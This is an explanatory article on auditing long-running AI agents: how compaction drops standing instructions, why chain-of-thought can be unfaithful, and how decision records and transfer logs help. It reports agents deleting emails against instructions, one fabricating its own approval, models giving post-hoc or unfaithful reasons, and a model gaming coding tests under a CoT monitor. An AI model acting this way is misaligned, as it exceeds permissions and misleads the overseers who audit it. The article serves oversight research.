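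The comparison of none before compaction and 30 after isn't quite fair, because the two halves of a session cover different stages of the work. An agent that is still reading the inbox may have less occasion to delete anything. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in a second condition, which resumed from the same summaries and mailboxes but repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, which suggests that the missing instruction caused many of the deletions. But the agent still sometimes disregarded an instruction it had just received. In one session it wrote something resembling an approval itself, then acted on it. In another it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool.

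The larger experiment measured how often instructions survive compaction. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing instructions, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and added each one to the first user message of 50 long histories. That gave 750 cases per method in each of three settings: an agent using tools, an agent doing research, and ordinary chat. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the instruction remained after compaction. A human who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with all of them.

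On average, 17% of the instructions survived. The average conceals an enormous spread, as this selection shows (percentage of instructions still present):

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the five latest turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a constraints section | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
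| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a constraints section | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |
| Separate extractor | 93.7 | 95.1 | 90.3 |

The general prompt is Anthropic's default, a request for anything helpful, including the state of the work and the next steps. The other comes from the open-source agent framework OpenClaw and has a section headed "Constraints & Preferences". This prompt made a large difference in the two agent settings, but the inbox agent also used it and lost the instruction in 15 of 20 summaries. Evidently the model doesn't always fill in a dedicated section.

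For a migration, the tool-use and research columns are more relevant than the chat column. Wang and colleagues built each chat history by joining an average of 128 separate conversations, so the subject keeps changing and an instruction from the first conversation may seem no longer to apply. The GPT-5.4-mini results use 220,000-token histories and only 300 cases, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest.

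The researchers also found 126 instructions that people had written for their own purposes in GitHub issues (requests to fix or change software) that coding agents had worked on. The best method kept 28.6% of them.

Instructions were more likely to survive compaction when they appeared later. With gpt-oss-120b and the constraints section, 36% survived in the tool-use setting when they came in the first message, 57% when they came halfway through and 80% when they came in the last message before compaction. But people tend to give standing instructions at the start, as the firm does with its deletion rule. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised survival from 24% to 38% for the same model and prompt. Repeating an instruction also helped, but the benefit levelled off by about 30 repetitions.

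The length of the history had a larger effect. Survival in the tool-use setting reached about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as they grew, while the summaries hardly changed in length. In that setting, gpt-oss-120b with the constraints section wrote about 530 tokens for a 10,000-token history and about 630 for a 100,000-token history, so a much smaller share of the longer history could fit in the summary.

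### Six summaries in a row

All of these tests involve one compaction, and the migration has six. Suppose each summary keeps 90% of the reasons in the text it replaces, and every reason is equally likely to survive each time. After six summaries, about 53% of Monday's reasons (0.9^6) are left. Reasons from later in the week pass through fewer summaries. If the agent records the same number of reasons in each stretch between compactions, about 75% of all its reasons are still in its context at the end of the run. Most of the losses are in the oldest material, which includes the reasons for the overall plan.

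The same arithmetic gives the probability that a single instruction survives. The deletion rule needs a better than 99% chance of surviving each summary to have a 95% chance of surviving all six.

Real summaries won't follow this formula exactly. An item that appears under a clear heading in one summary may be more likely to reach the next, because the model can copy it. But the old summary sits at the start of the next history, and Wang and colleagues found that instructions near the start did worst. The formula also counts only omissions, and summaries can distort items too. "Delete the old tables once the data manager confirms" may become "the old tables are due for deletion", and the next summary will then preserve the wrong version.

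Merging notes in persistent memory carries a similar risk. Suppose the agent has recorded in one note that the old orders table is fully copied and no longer needed, and in another that it must not delete any old table without confirmation. A harness that merges notes by subject could combine them into "the old orders table is no longer needed and can be deleted". The merged note omits the confirmation requirement, yet looks more authoritative than either original. An auditor who finds it can't tell that the requirement existed unless the harness kept the original notes.

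### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to keep standing instructions in a separate list, outside the summary. The harness attaches this list word for word after every compaction. People often call this *pinning*. A pinned instruction can be lost at only one point, when it enters the list, instead of six.

The extractor in the last row of the table automates this. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives and, if it contains an instruction meant to last, adds a one-sentence version to the list. It needs no training and took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. Telling the summariser to preserve every lasting instruction worked much less well. In the chat setting, it raised gpt-oss-120b from 1.3% to 24.8%, compared with 90.3% for the extractor.

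Attaching the instruction after the summary also made the model more likely to follow it. In a test where gpt-oss-120b could respond freely or call tools, it complied in 99.7% of cases with the instruction attached, compared with 32% after compaction alone and 28% when it had never received the instruction.

The extractor did worst on instructions about what the agent is allowed to do, such as the deletion rule, keeping 88% of them. It reads only user messages, so it would miss a restriction that the agent found in a configuration file. The published procedure adds instructions to the list but doesn't describe removing them, so the deletion rule would stay there after the data manager had confirmed. For a planned run like the migration, it would be simpler for the firm to enter its few standing instructions into the list by hand on Monday morning.

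The model can still disobey a pinned instruction, just as the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions despite a fresh reminder. The delete tool in that experiment had no approval check. If an action can't be undone, the tool should not run until the harness has a recorded approval, so that the safeguard works even if the summary drops the rule.

*Masking* makes room in the context by removing old tool output while keeping the user's instructions and the agent's own explanations verbatim. OpenCode keeps the most recent 40,000 tokens of tool output and replaces anything older with a marker. Tool output is often the bulkiest part of a coding agent's history, and the harness can usually fetch it again by rereading the file or repeating the search. Masking needs no model call, it can't distort anything, and the markers show an auditor where something is missing. Unlike masking, the crude method in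 the top row of the table discards whole turns, including what the user wrote, so it kept almost no instructions.

Masking removes the evidence behind the agent's conclusions. The agent can still see its Monday conclusion that backups run nightly, but not the schedule it read, so it is less likely to notice a mistake. If it reads the file again on Thursday, it gets Thursday's version, which helps with the work but doesn't show an auditor what the agent saw on Monday. Verbatim text also takes up more space. Tirmazi and colleagues construct a case in which selecting items from a list of 1,024 needs ten times as many bits as a freely written summary. In a long enough run, messages alone will fill the context, and then OpenCode summarises as well. Masking delays summaries and makes them rarer, which helps considerably because the losses multiply.

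Another approach is to store the full history and choose which parts to show the model only when a new request arrives. Yang and colleagues' system, RECAP, does this by ranking older messages by how much attention the model gave them earlier and by the names they share with the request. It always keeps every user message and the latest edit to each file. Because RECAP knows the request, which corresponds to Bob's question, before it selects messages, it largely avoids the theorem's central difficulty. Anything it leaves out of one call can return in a later one. On a set of interactive coding tasks, RECAP roughly halved the history in each call at comparable quality.

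RECAP suits a conversation better than a long solo run, though. It makes its choice when the user sends a message and keeps it fixed while the agent works through its tool calls, so an agent given only one request would never trigger a new choice. The system also needs access to the model's internal attention values, which providers of closed models don't normally share.

Agents can also learn when to summarise their context. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model to write a summary when it reaches a natural break, such as having found the cause of a bug. Prompting wasn't enough, because the untrained model rarely summarised before it had to. Training raised its success rate on a standard set of coding tasks from 30.4% to 39.6%. The share of summaries that left out important task information fell from 3.1% to 0.2% during the last stage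 of training, according to a keyword search with some manual checks.

These results are less reassuring for an auditor than they look, because the only reward in that last stage was for finished code that passed its tests. A model trained this way learns to keep whatever helps it pass. It isn't rewarded for keeping an instruction whose violation the tests can't detect, or an explanation that only a reviewer would want. Breaks between stages are probably still better moments to summarise than the middle of a file, and a harness can combine this timing with pinned instructions.

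Gemini CLI's extra check after each summary is easy to add, but Rombaut's study examines how the agents work and doesn't measure how much the check catches. Like the summary call, the checking call runs without access to later questions. It would probably still catch a missing deletion rule if the harness prompts it to compare the summary with each of the user's instructions.

### Will better models and longer windows remove the problem?

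Some of the evidence above suggests that they will. With the whole list of addresses in its context, Claude Opus 4.8 made almost no mistakes across half a million tokens. GPT-5.4-mini, far from the strongest model available, kept 98% of instructions in one setting when the prompt had a place for them. Several models now accept a million tokens at once. If the migration's six compactions happened at 200,000 tokens each, a million-token window would need only one, and by the earlier arithmetic 90% of Monday's reasons would survive instead of 53%.

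But a long history can make a model less likely to follow an instruction even without compaction. In the test where gpt-oss-120b could call tools, it followed the instruction in 73% of cases with the complete history in its context, and in 99.7% with a short summary followed by the instruction. The instruction was in the input both times, so an auditor who confirmed that the model had received it still couldn't assume that it had much influence. Stronger models may do better. Wang and colleagues didn't test the newest ones with million-token windows because of the cost (their runs with GPT-5.4-mini alone cost about $800).

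Developers also have reasons to compact a context that still fits in the window. In the AutoCompact experiments, no run came close to filling the 256,000-token window, yet the trained model solved more tasks when it compacted than when the researchers made the harness ignore its requests to compact. The advantage was 19.9 percentage points with a budget of $0.10 per task and 1.9 points with a budget of $4. A shorter context costs less and contains fewer abandoned ideas, so summaries will probably remain common however large windows become.

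Longer windows also encourage longer runs. Chai and colleagues note that some test histories already reach several million tokens. Their system, KVMEM, stores the model's processed form of old text outside the window and loads the relevant parts at each step. On a set of long programming tasks, this raised the success rate from 43.8% with ordinary compaction to 48.4%. When its storage fills up, KVMEM also uses summaries. A summary made after a million tokens has to cover more material than any that Wang and colleagues tested, and their results got worse as the amount of material increased.

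The objection is largely right about standing instructions but wrong as a general claim. The deletion rule is only seven words long, and nothing forces a summary to omit it. Better models should omit it less often, but even a 98% chance of keeping it in each summary leaves only an 89% chance after six, so pinning it is still worthwhile. The auditor's questions are harder to prepare for because nobody knows them when the model writes the summary. There are too many possible questions to cover, and a more capable model has the same limit on what fits. If she wants to know why the agent deleted the orders table instead of archiving it, the reason has to be recorded outside the summary.

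## Recording reasons and testing whether they are the real ones

The auditor wants to know why the agent deleted the orders table instead of archiving it. The harness kept the full history, so she can see which files the agent read on Thursday, the delete command and its result. But the history may not include a reason for the deletion, and any reason recorded there may not be what led to the choice.

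### Four ways a reason goes missing

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the *chain of thought*, and it is the obvious place to look for a reason. It can fail the auditor in four ways:

| What happened | What the auditor finds | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The model never wrote a reason | An action with no reasoning before it | A rule that the agent must give a reason before certain actions |
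| The model wrote a reason, but later calls didn't include it | A reason in storage that the model no longer had, or nothing if the harness didn't store it | Storing the text as soon as it arrives |
| The provider withheld the reasoning | An empty field, an encrypted block or a summary | Requesting summaries, and asking the agent for a separate record |
| The model wrote a reason that didn't drive the choice | A clear and convincing explanation | Testing the reason |

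A false reason probably does the most damage, because a gap at least prompts the auditor to keep looking.

Reasons are most likely to be missing for actions that look simple. Many current models adjust how much they reason before each response and may skip reasoning when a request seems easy. Deleting a database table takes one short command, so it may seem easy even when the firm could lose a lot.

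### What customers can read and keep

Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe what reasoning the main providers release to customers. None of the three companies provides the raw text through these services.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable summary | On request for newer models, by default for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | On request | On request, sometimes empty |
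| Full reasoning | Encrypted copy | Opaque item, encrypted if OpenAI doesn't store the response | Encrypted copy |
| Reasoning from earlier turns | Newer models receive it, older ones don't | GPT-5.6 models receive it by default, earlier ones don't | Google's server manages it, or the customer resends it unchanged |

The encrypted copy lets the model pick up its earlier reasoning in a later call, but an auditor can't read it. If the harness didn't request summaries, she can't read any of the week's reasoning, so the firm should turn summaries on before the run starts. A different model writes Anthropic's summaries, so the auditor is reading another model's account of the reasoning. A firm that needs the raw text can run an open model such as gpt-oss-120b on its own computers.

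A "turn" can last for days because it includes every tool call the agent makes before it finishes its response. On older Claude models, the reasoning stays available during the turn and disappears when the next user message arrives. In the migration, that message could be the data manager's confirmation on Thursday, so the model would lose its earlier reasoning just before it decided what to delete.

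Newer models retain their reasoning for longer, but compaction can still remove it. Anthropic's migration guide *preserved thinking* recommends that harnesses that write their own summaries start the next request from the summary and leave out all earlier turns and reasoning. Switching models can have the same effect. If the firm moves the run from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 on Wednesday to save money, the new model can't read the old one's reasoning.

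Some Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls. These help the person watching follow the run, but they are an unreliable record of reasons because the model can skip any update and writes fewer of them in long chains of tool calls.

The harness can't easily get around these restrictions by asking for the reasoning in the ordinary response. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse requests meant to elicit their internal reasoning. A prompt for a decision record should instead ask for the choice, the alternatives and the facts that support the choice, and someone should test the wording before a long run depends on it.

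### Asking the agent afterwards

The simplest way to fill a gap is to ask the agent why it did something. Suppose that on Tuesday it moved the customers table before the orders table because a report had locked the orders table for an hour. The agent noted the lock in its reasoning, but Tuesday evening's summary included only which table it moved first.

On Friday the data manager asks why the customer records were moved first. The model receives the summary and the question, and answers that orders refer to customers, so the customer records had to be in place first. This is a sensible reason and might convince an experienced engineer, but the model worked it out on Friday from general knowledge and would probably give the same answer whatever had happened on Tuesday.

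People usually call this *post-hoc rationalisation*. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the ways agents fail to be transparent. The agent needn't be trying to deceive anyone, because a model asked why it did something can produce an explanation without access to the original reason.

A later account can still be a useful lead. If the agent mentions a locked table, the auditor can search Tuesday's tool results for the lock. Finding it would show that the lock existed and that the agent had received the information, though not that the lock determined the order. If the account contains nothing she can check, it adds almost nothing to the trace.

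### How often reasoning text omits the real cause

Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence, because the model at least had the same information when writing the text and making the choice. But the text may still be wrong about what caused the choice. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation *faithful* if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to produce the decision.

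One common test introduces a known influence on a model's answer and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the result as models admitting their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time, but the rate varied, averaging 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models date from early 2025, and the test used exam questions, so the results may not apply to newer models or to agent tasks such as a database migration.

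The problem also appears without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that a model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. At least one of the two explanations must support a wrong answer. The paper's own experiments found reasoning that contained no false statement but left out a deciding factor. In one case, the model's background knowledge overrode the user's explicit request, and nothing in the reasoning showed this.

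Some researchers look inside the model. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that traced the internal computation behind individual answers. In some cases the model started from an answer it had been given and made up plausible steps leading to it, which was visible in the trace but not in the text. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which internal concepts affected a model's answer and found that the written reasoning didn't always mention the important ones.

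Other experiments change the reasoning text itself. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into it and measures the effect. If the model reaches the right answer despite a wrong intermediate step, it probably wasn't relying on that step. How much the text matters depends on how hard the task is. A model may need to write out a long calculation to get it right, but it can answer an easy question without using what it wrote. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. It also cites a 2026 study of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer.

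This is awkward for auditors because many of the choices they care about require little calculation. An agent may need pages of reasoning to work out why a migration script corrupts dates, and those pages probably contribute to the solution. It needs almost no reasoning to decide whether to delete a table it has finished copying, so the text before that decision may have had little influence on it.

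Longer explanations don't necessarily help either. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 simulations in which an agent chose at each of 20 steps whether to take a reward immediately or keep waiting. They then analysed 13,780 explanations from agents that stopped waiting. Longer explanations were more likely to contradict themselves by arguing for both options. This association was found only among agents that stopped waiting, and it doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the contradictions. Agents that stopped early cited impulse, while those that stopped later cited fatigue. Twenty steps don't tire a language model, so the mentions of fatigue probably reflect how people write about waiting.

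### Useful evidence or an unreliable record?

The case for reading chains of thought is that they help monitors catch misbehaviour. *Monitorability* is how well a reader, usually another model, can detect misbehaviour from the available text. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to monitor another that was learning to solve coding tasks. The monitored model sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The monitor caught far more of this cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. The monitored model often stated its plans to cheat in plain words, perhaps because it needed the text to work them out.

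*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* takes the opposing view that people trust this text more than they should. It looks like an explanation, so they treat it as one, including in legal and other high-stakes work. A model could, for instance, write sound legal arguments for a conclusion it reached because of a bias in its training data.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because monitoring and auditing have different requirements. A monitor that reads thousands of steps is valuable even if it misses some misbehaviour, but an auditor examining one deletion needs to know whether the reasoning recorded for it is accurate. She can also learn more from what the text includes than from what it omits. Reasoning such as "the manager hasn't confirmed, but I'll delete it anyway" is strong evidence of a violation, while reasoning that includes only a harmless reason is weak evidence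 that nothing else was involved.

Reasoning that omits a cue is weak evidence that the cue had no influence, and how weak depends on how often a model's reasoning includes what influenced it. Suppose some cue, such as the Friday deadline, improperly influences 30% of an agent's deletions. The reasoning mentions the cue in 25% of those deletions and in none of the deletions it didn't influence. When the auditor finds no mention of the cue, the probability that it influenced the deletion falls only from 30% to about 24%. If the reasoning mentioned the cue in 90% of the deletions it influenced, the probability would fall to about 4%.

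OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that rates measured on older models apply to the one she is examining. The harness should still store whatever reasoning text it receives, since the text takes little storage and is occasionally decisive. But the firm shouldn't rely on it as the official record of why the agent acted.

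### When to write a decision record

A *decision record* is a short entry, written when the agent makes a choice, that gives the choice, the alternatives, the reason and the assumptions behind it. Writing one for each of the migration's 4,000 model calls would bury the important decisions. The agent should write one when:

- it can't undo the action, such as deleting a table or sending an email to customers
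- the action is expensive, such as renting a large server for two days
- the choice changes the plan, such as moving the tables in a different order or dropping a check

The migration might need 45 records, 30 for deletions and 15 for other choices. At 200 words each, they total 9,000 words, which the auditor can read in about 40 minutes. Reading the whole trace would take 67 hours.

The harness should require the record before it runs the action, which it can do by making the delete tool reject any call without a record number. A record written afterwards has the same weakness as the Friday explanation, especially if a compaction happened in between.

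The harness should also fill in whatever it can establish without the model, including the time, the call number and which message granted permission. If the model supplies these, it may cite a message that doesn't exist. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a similar bundle for auditors, the "Minimal Explanation Packet". It combines a summary of the plan, tool inputs and outputs, and hashes of the evidence, which are short codes that change if someone alters a file. They haven't tested the packet in a deployed system.

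### A record for the Thursday deletion

In this version of the example, the data manager did confirm the deletion. The harness requires decision records but doesn't recheck assumptions before each deletion.

| Field | Entry | Filled in by |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | D-31, Thursday 14:09, model call 2,970 | Harness |
| Choice | Delete the old orders table | Agent |
| Alternatives | Archive it: the archive is too small. Copy it first: takes three hours, and last night's backup already contains it. Wait until Friday: the invoices table needs the space today. | Agent |
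| Reason | The new database has every order, and deleting the old table frees space for the invoices | Agent |
| Assumptions | Row counts match (checked Thursday 13:55). Backups run nightly (checked Monday 09:40). | Agent, with check times from the harness |
| Permission | Rule: delete nothing until the data manager confirms. Confirmation: her message of Thursday 11:52. | Harness |
| Loss if wrong | At most one day of changes | Agent |
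| What would change the choice | No confirmation, missing rows or no recent backup | Agent |

The auditor can check whether the agent had permission by opening the message from 11:52 and seeing if it covers the orders table. She can also see why the agent didn't archive the table. The date beside the backup assumption shows that nobody had checked it for three days. Once she finds that the schedule changed on Tuesday, she knows that the argument against copying the table was wrong and that the estimated loss was too low.

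She still can't be sure that the agent deleted the table because it needed the space. The model wrote that reason, and it could be as unfaithful as any other text the model writes. But she can check the specific claims in the record, and she can test the prediction in the last field about what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

### Why people stop keeping records

The idea of recording reasons is much older than AI agents. In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed a system for recording the questions that come up in planning, the possible answers and the arguments for and against each. Later researchers built software around similar schemes and called the subject *design rationale*. In 2011, the software developer Michael Nygard popularised a much simpler format, the *architecture decision record*. Each record is a page or two, stored with the code, and gives a decision,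 its context, its status and its consequences. If the team later changes the decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

Detailed rationale systems never became routine in most software teams. They interrupted people in the middle of a design problem and made them sort half-formed thoughts into categories. Jonathan Grudin wrote in 1988 that people resist shared office software when they have to do the extra work and somebody else gets the benefit. Rationale systems had the same problem, because a designer who records a decision today mainly helps whoever maintains the product three years later.

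Getting an agent to write records is easy, because the harness can block it from continuing until it does, but someone still has to read them. An agent can give "this is the best option" as its reason 45 times, and nobody will notice if the records go unread during the run. A reviewer could check a few each day against the trace, which would also show whether the agent was leaving out important choices. A short form also helps, because a long one gives the model more room for filler.

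### Making every step's inputs explicit

A decision record lists the facts the agent considered relevant, but the model may have received hundreds of pages of other text in the same call, any of which could have influenced the decision. *NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove this uncertainty by limiting what each step can receive.

NormCode is a language for writing plans, partway between ordinary English and computer code. Each step names a result, an operation and its inputs. For example, a step might produce a summary by applying "summarize the text" to a raw document. The system passes the model only the inputs the step declares. If a later step declares only the summary, the model can't use the original document by accident.

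In the migration, the deletion step might list the table's name, the row counts, the data manager's confirmation and the backup schedule as its inputs. The auditor could read everything the model received for that step in about a minute. If the plan's author had forgotten the confirmation, the auditor could spot the omission before the run began. NormCode numbers each step and stores every intermediate result, so she could also trace the backup schedule to the step that read it. It separates steps that call a model from steps that only rearrange data, which narrows down where a judgement could have gone wrong.

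Explicit inputs rule out some causes of a step's output but don't identify the actual one. A model that receives four facts may still ignore three of them, or rely on something it learned in training. NormCode also needs a plan that breaks the work down in advance, whereas a coding agent often chooses its next step based on the result of its last command. Isolating steps can also hide a useful warning. If a colleague mentions the new backup schedule in a message about something else, a step that doesn't list that message as an input won't receive it.

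The evidence so far is modest. Guan and colleagues report 100% accuracy on adding numbers in different bases, and they used NormCode to run its own compiler, which turns a draft into an executable plan. Both tasks have a known structure. For a long run with many surprises, it would probably be better to isolate only the few irreversible steps and let the agent work normally on everything else.

### Testing a stated reason

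If the harness saved the model's input for a decision, the auditor can check a reason by removing it and running the step again. In the Thursday record, the agent gave nightly backups as a reason for not copying the orders table. She can test that claim with a *counterfactual test*:

1. She writes down what the record predicts. Without the note about nightly backups, the agent should copy the table first, or at least check the schedule.
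2. She makes a second version of the saved input and removes the note wherever it appears, including in summaries.
3. She runs both versions 20 times each with a simulated delete tool, so that no run can touch real data. She needs several runs because a model can respond differently to the same input.
4. She compares how often the agent deletes the table without copying it.

Suppose the agent skips the copy in 19 of 20 runs with the note and 4 of 20 without it. The note clearly affects the model's choice in this situation, so the stated reason has passed a serious test. If the counts are 19 and 18, the note made little difference, and the agent may have skipped the copy for another reason, such as the three hours it would take.

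*Position* (2026) argues for training models to be more self-consistent and gives a formal test of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. The tester writes a new prompt that changes the factors the chain of thought described as decisive. The reasoning counts as faithful if the model's behaviour on both the original and new prompts matches what the chain of thought implies. The paper also suggests using this measure as a training objective, which could make future reasoning text more reliable.

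Twenty runs are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. The auditor would need about 140 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 95% from one of 85%. That may be practical for one deletion but not for all 30.

Even a large test can mislead when the agent has two sufficient reasons. If the nightly backup and the three-hour delay would each have led it to skip the copy, removing either one changes nothing, and both look irrelevant. The auditor should then remove both together. The test also can't reveal a cause she hasn't thought of, but if she suspects that the Friday deadline made the agent hurry, she can remove the deadline and see whether the agent behaves differently.

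A positive result shows how the model tends to behave with that input, but the single call on Thursday might have produced one of its rarer responses. The provider may also have changed or retired the model by the time she runs the test.

Recent changes by model providers make the test harder to run properly. On the models and accounts covered by Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, editing an earlier message causes an error unless the customer lets the system drop the reasoning that followed it. Anthropic introduced this check to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models. From GPT-6.2 onward, OpenAI also drops reasoning that comes after an edited passage, though deleting a whole item and leaving the rest unedited doesn't by itself trigger this.

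If the auditor removes the backup note and the system drops three days of reasoning along with it, she has changed two things at once. She can make the comparison fair by removing the earlier reasoning from both versions, but then neither version matches what the model received on Thursday. Both providers allow additions at the end of the history, so she can instead leave the history unchanged and add a message such as "Backups now run weekly." This tests whether the agent would have responded to a correction, which is slightly different from whether it relied on the old note, because a new message draws attention to the subject.

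An outside auditor should run the test from the firm's account. On some of the newest Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it. If she replays the saved input from her own account, Anthropic's system drops the reasoning and continues without an error, so she could complete all 40 runs without realising that the model never received its earlier reasoning.

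## Choosing what to log at each step

A counterfactual test is only possible if the harness saved what the model received when it made the decision. Most harnesses already store the full transcript of a run, so it may look as if nothing is hidden. The transcript does contain every message, tool call and result in order, but it doesn't by itself tell the auditor of the Thursday deletion:

- which parts of the transcript were in the model's input at 14:10
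- what Tuesday's summary left out
- which notes the harness loaded from persistent memory
- which approval, if any, covered this deletion

It can even mislead her, because Monday's deletion rule is near the top whether or not the model still received it on Thursday.

The objection is stronger if the harness saves the exact input of every call. She could then read what the model received at 14:10 and compare two inputs to see what a summary had dropped. But the note "Backups of the old tables run nightly" still wouldn't show which file it came from, and a "go ahead" message wouldn't show which table it referred to. The harness can record these connections most easily when it moves the text.

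### What to record at each transfer

Shah and Kathrotia propose logging a short record at every state transfer. In their analysis, a transfer can let in unchecked content, lose information when it rewrites text, or restore an earlier state incompletely. The table adapts their scheme to the migration.

| Transfer | What to record | What the auditor can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Source, time, the tool call that produced it, a hash of the content, how far to trust it | Where did this belief come from? |
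| Context assembly | Hashes of the rule files, tool descriptions and memories loaded, and which rules the harness enforces | What did the model receive at this call? |
| Compaction | Names and standing instructions kept or dropped, and a pointer to the full text | Had the model lost the deletion rule? |
| Memory write | The passages the note came from, who wrote it, any check it passed | What was this note based on? |
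| Consolidation | The notes that went in, the notes replaced, the authority behind each claim | Did an original note contain a restriction? |
| Action | Tool, arguments, inputs, approval and how often it has been used, time | Was the agent allowed to do this? |
| Rollback | The saved states restored, and the effects that remain | Did the recovery undo everything it should have? |
| Delegation | The task, information and permissions passed on, and what came back | Did the sub-agent receive the rule? |

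The context record includes a list of enforced rules because a rule in a file may only be advice to the model. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which 84–96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the harness. If the migration's rule file forbids deletions, the auditor needs to know whether the delete tool would have blocked a deletion.

Consolidation records matter because merging notes often removes restrictions. One study tested 49 combinations of memory system and model, and in 48 of them a merged note had more authority than its source justified. Storing an authority label with each note eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

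The scheme covers what the agent believed and whether it had permission much better than why it acted. Each action record should therefore also include the number of the matching decision record, such as D-31 for the orders table.

### One format for every record

All eight kinds of record share a format with six groups of fields:

1. The type of transfer, the step, the session, the time on the harness's clock, and a hash of the previous record, which helps reveal later changes to the log.
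2. The component that acted, the person responsible, and the permission in force.
3. The pieces of text that went in, each with an identifier, a hash and labels for trust and sensitivity.
4. The pieces that came out, with the same details and pointers to the full text.
5. The checks that ran, their results, whether code or a model performed them, and the standing instructions in force.
6. For actions and rollbacks, the identifiers of the saved states involved.

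Because the output of one transfer is the input of another, the third and fourth groups connect the records into a chain. The auditor could trace the backup assumption like this:

1. The action record for the deletion lists the inputs to model call 2,970. One of them is memory note 14.
2. The context record shows that the harness loaded note 14 from persistent memory.
3. The memory record shows that the agent wrote note 14 on Monday at 09:41, based on tool result 52.
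4. The observation record shows that result 52 was the backup scheduler's configuration file, which the agent read at 09:40.

If the hash of the current file differs from the one in the observation record, the file has changed since Monday. She follows the pointer to the saved text to find out what changed. This takes her a few minutes, and she doesn't have to guess which of several thousand entries are relevant.

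If a harness summarises a hundred trusted messages together with one untrusted web page and gives the summary the lowest trust label among its sources, everything in the summary becomes untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

Harness code should write these records, as it does the time and permission in a decision record, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The model also can't list what a compaction summary left out. The records should go to a store the agent can't modify, since an agent with write access could remove evidence of a mistake, either by accident or because something it read led it to.

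Some checks, such as whether a paraphrased summary still contains the deletion rule, need a model. For these, the harness should save the checking model's prompt and answer so that the auditor can judge the check.

### How well the records locate faults

Shah and Kathrotia tested their scheme on 240 runs of several steps each. Half of the runs were harmless, and included approved deletions and similar actions so that a log with too little information might raise false alarms. The other 120 contained planted faults of six kinds, 20 runs each:

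- instructions hidden in outside content, with false information about their source
- a summary that dropped a user's instruction
- merged notes that gave a claim too much authority
- reuse of an approval after a rollback
- a rollback that left old state on the model's server
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or mishandled untrusted content

The comparison included a log of only tool calls and records in the style of OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does.

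| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Root-cause step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry style | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by code | 91.7% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records, with model checks | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

Checks by ordinary code caught most of the omissions. They missed instructions that a summary had lost in paraphrase while keeping every name and identifier, and the model checks caught most of those.

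Shah and Kathrotia then removed groups of fields from the full records. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the share of root causes found fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. It fell to 65.0% without the permission and saved-state fields, and to 83.3% without the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite.

In runs, those losses are 60, 40 and 18, which add up to 118, the number of faults that the full records located. This suggests that each planted fault depended on just one group of fields. Real failures probably involve more overlap between groups. For example, a stale note may reach the model through a merged memory after a summary has dropped the instruction that would have prevented the damage.

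The test shows that the records contain enough information to find these six kinds of fault. The 98% success rate at finding causes may not carry over to a real migration, because Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that match their scheme, planted them in synthetic runs and analysed them with their own software. The OpenTelemetry-style log was unlikely to reveal faults that its fields don't describe. A fairer test would use failures from working agents, or faults chosen by people who don't know the scheme.

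Time is less of a concern. Writing a record and running the code checks took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the transfer. Even at 81.6 microseconds each, 8,000 records would add less than a second to the week. Model checks take much longer, and Shah and Kathrotia didn't measure their overhead on real failures.

### What happens without approvals and timestamps

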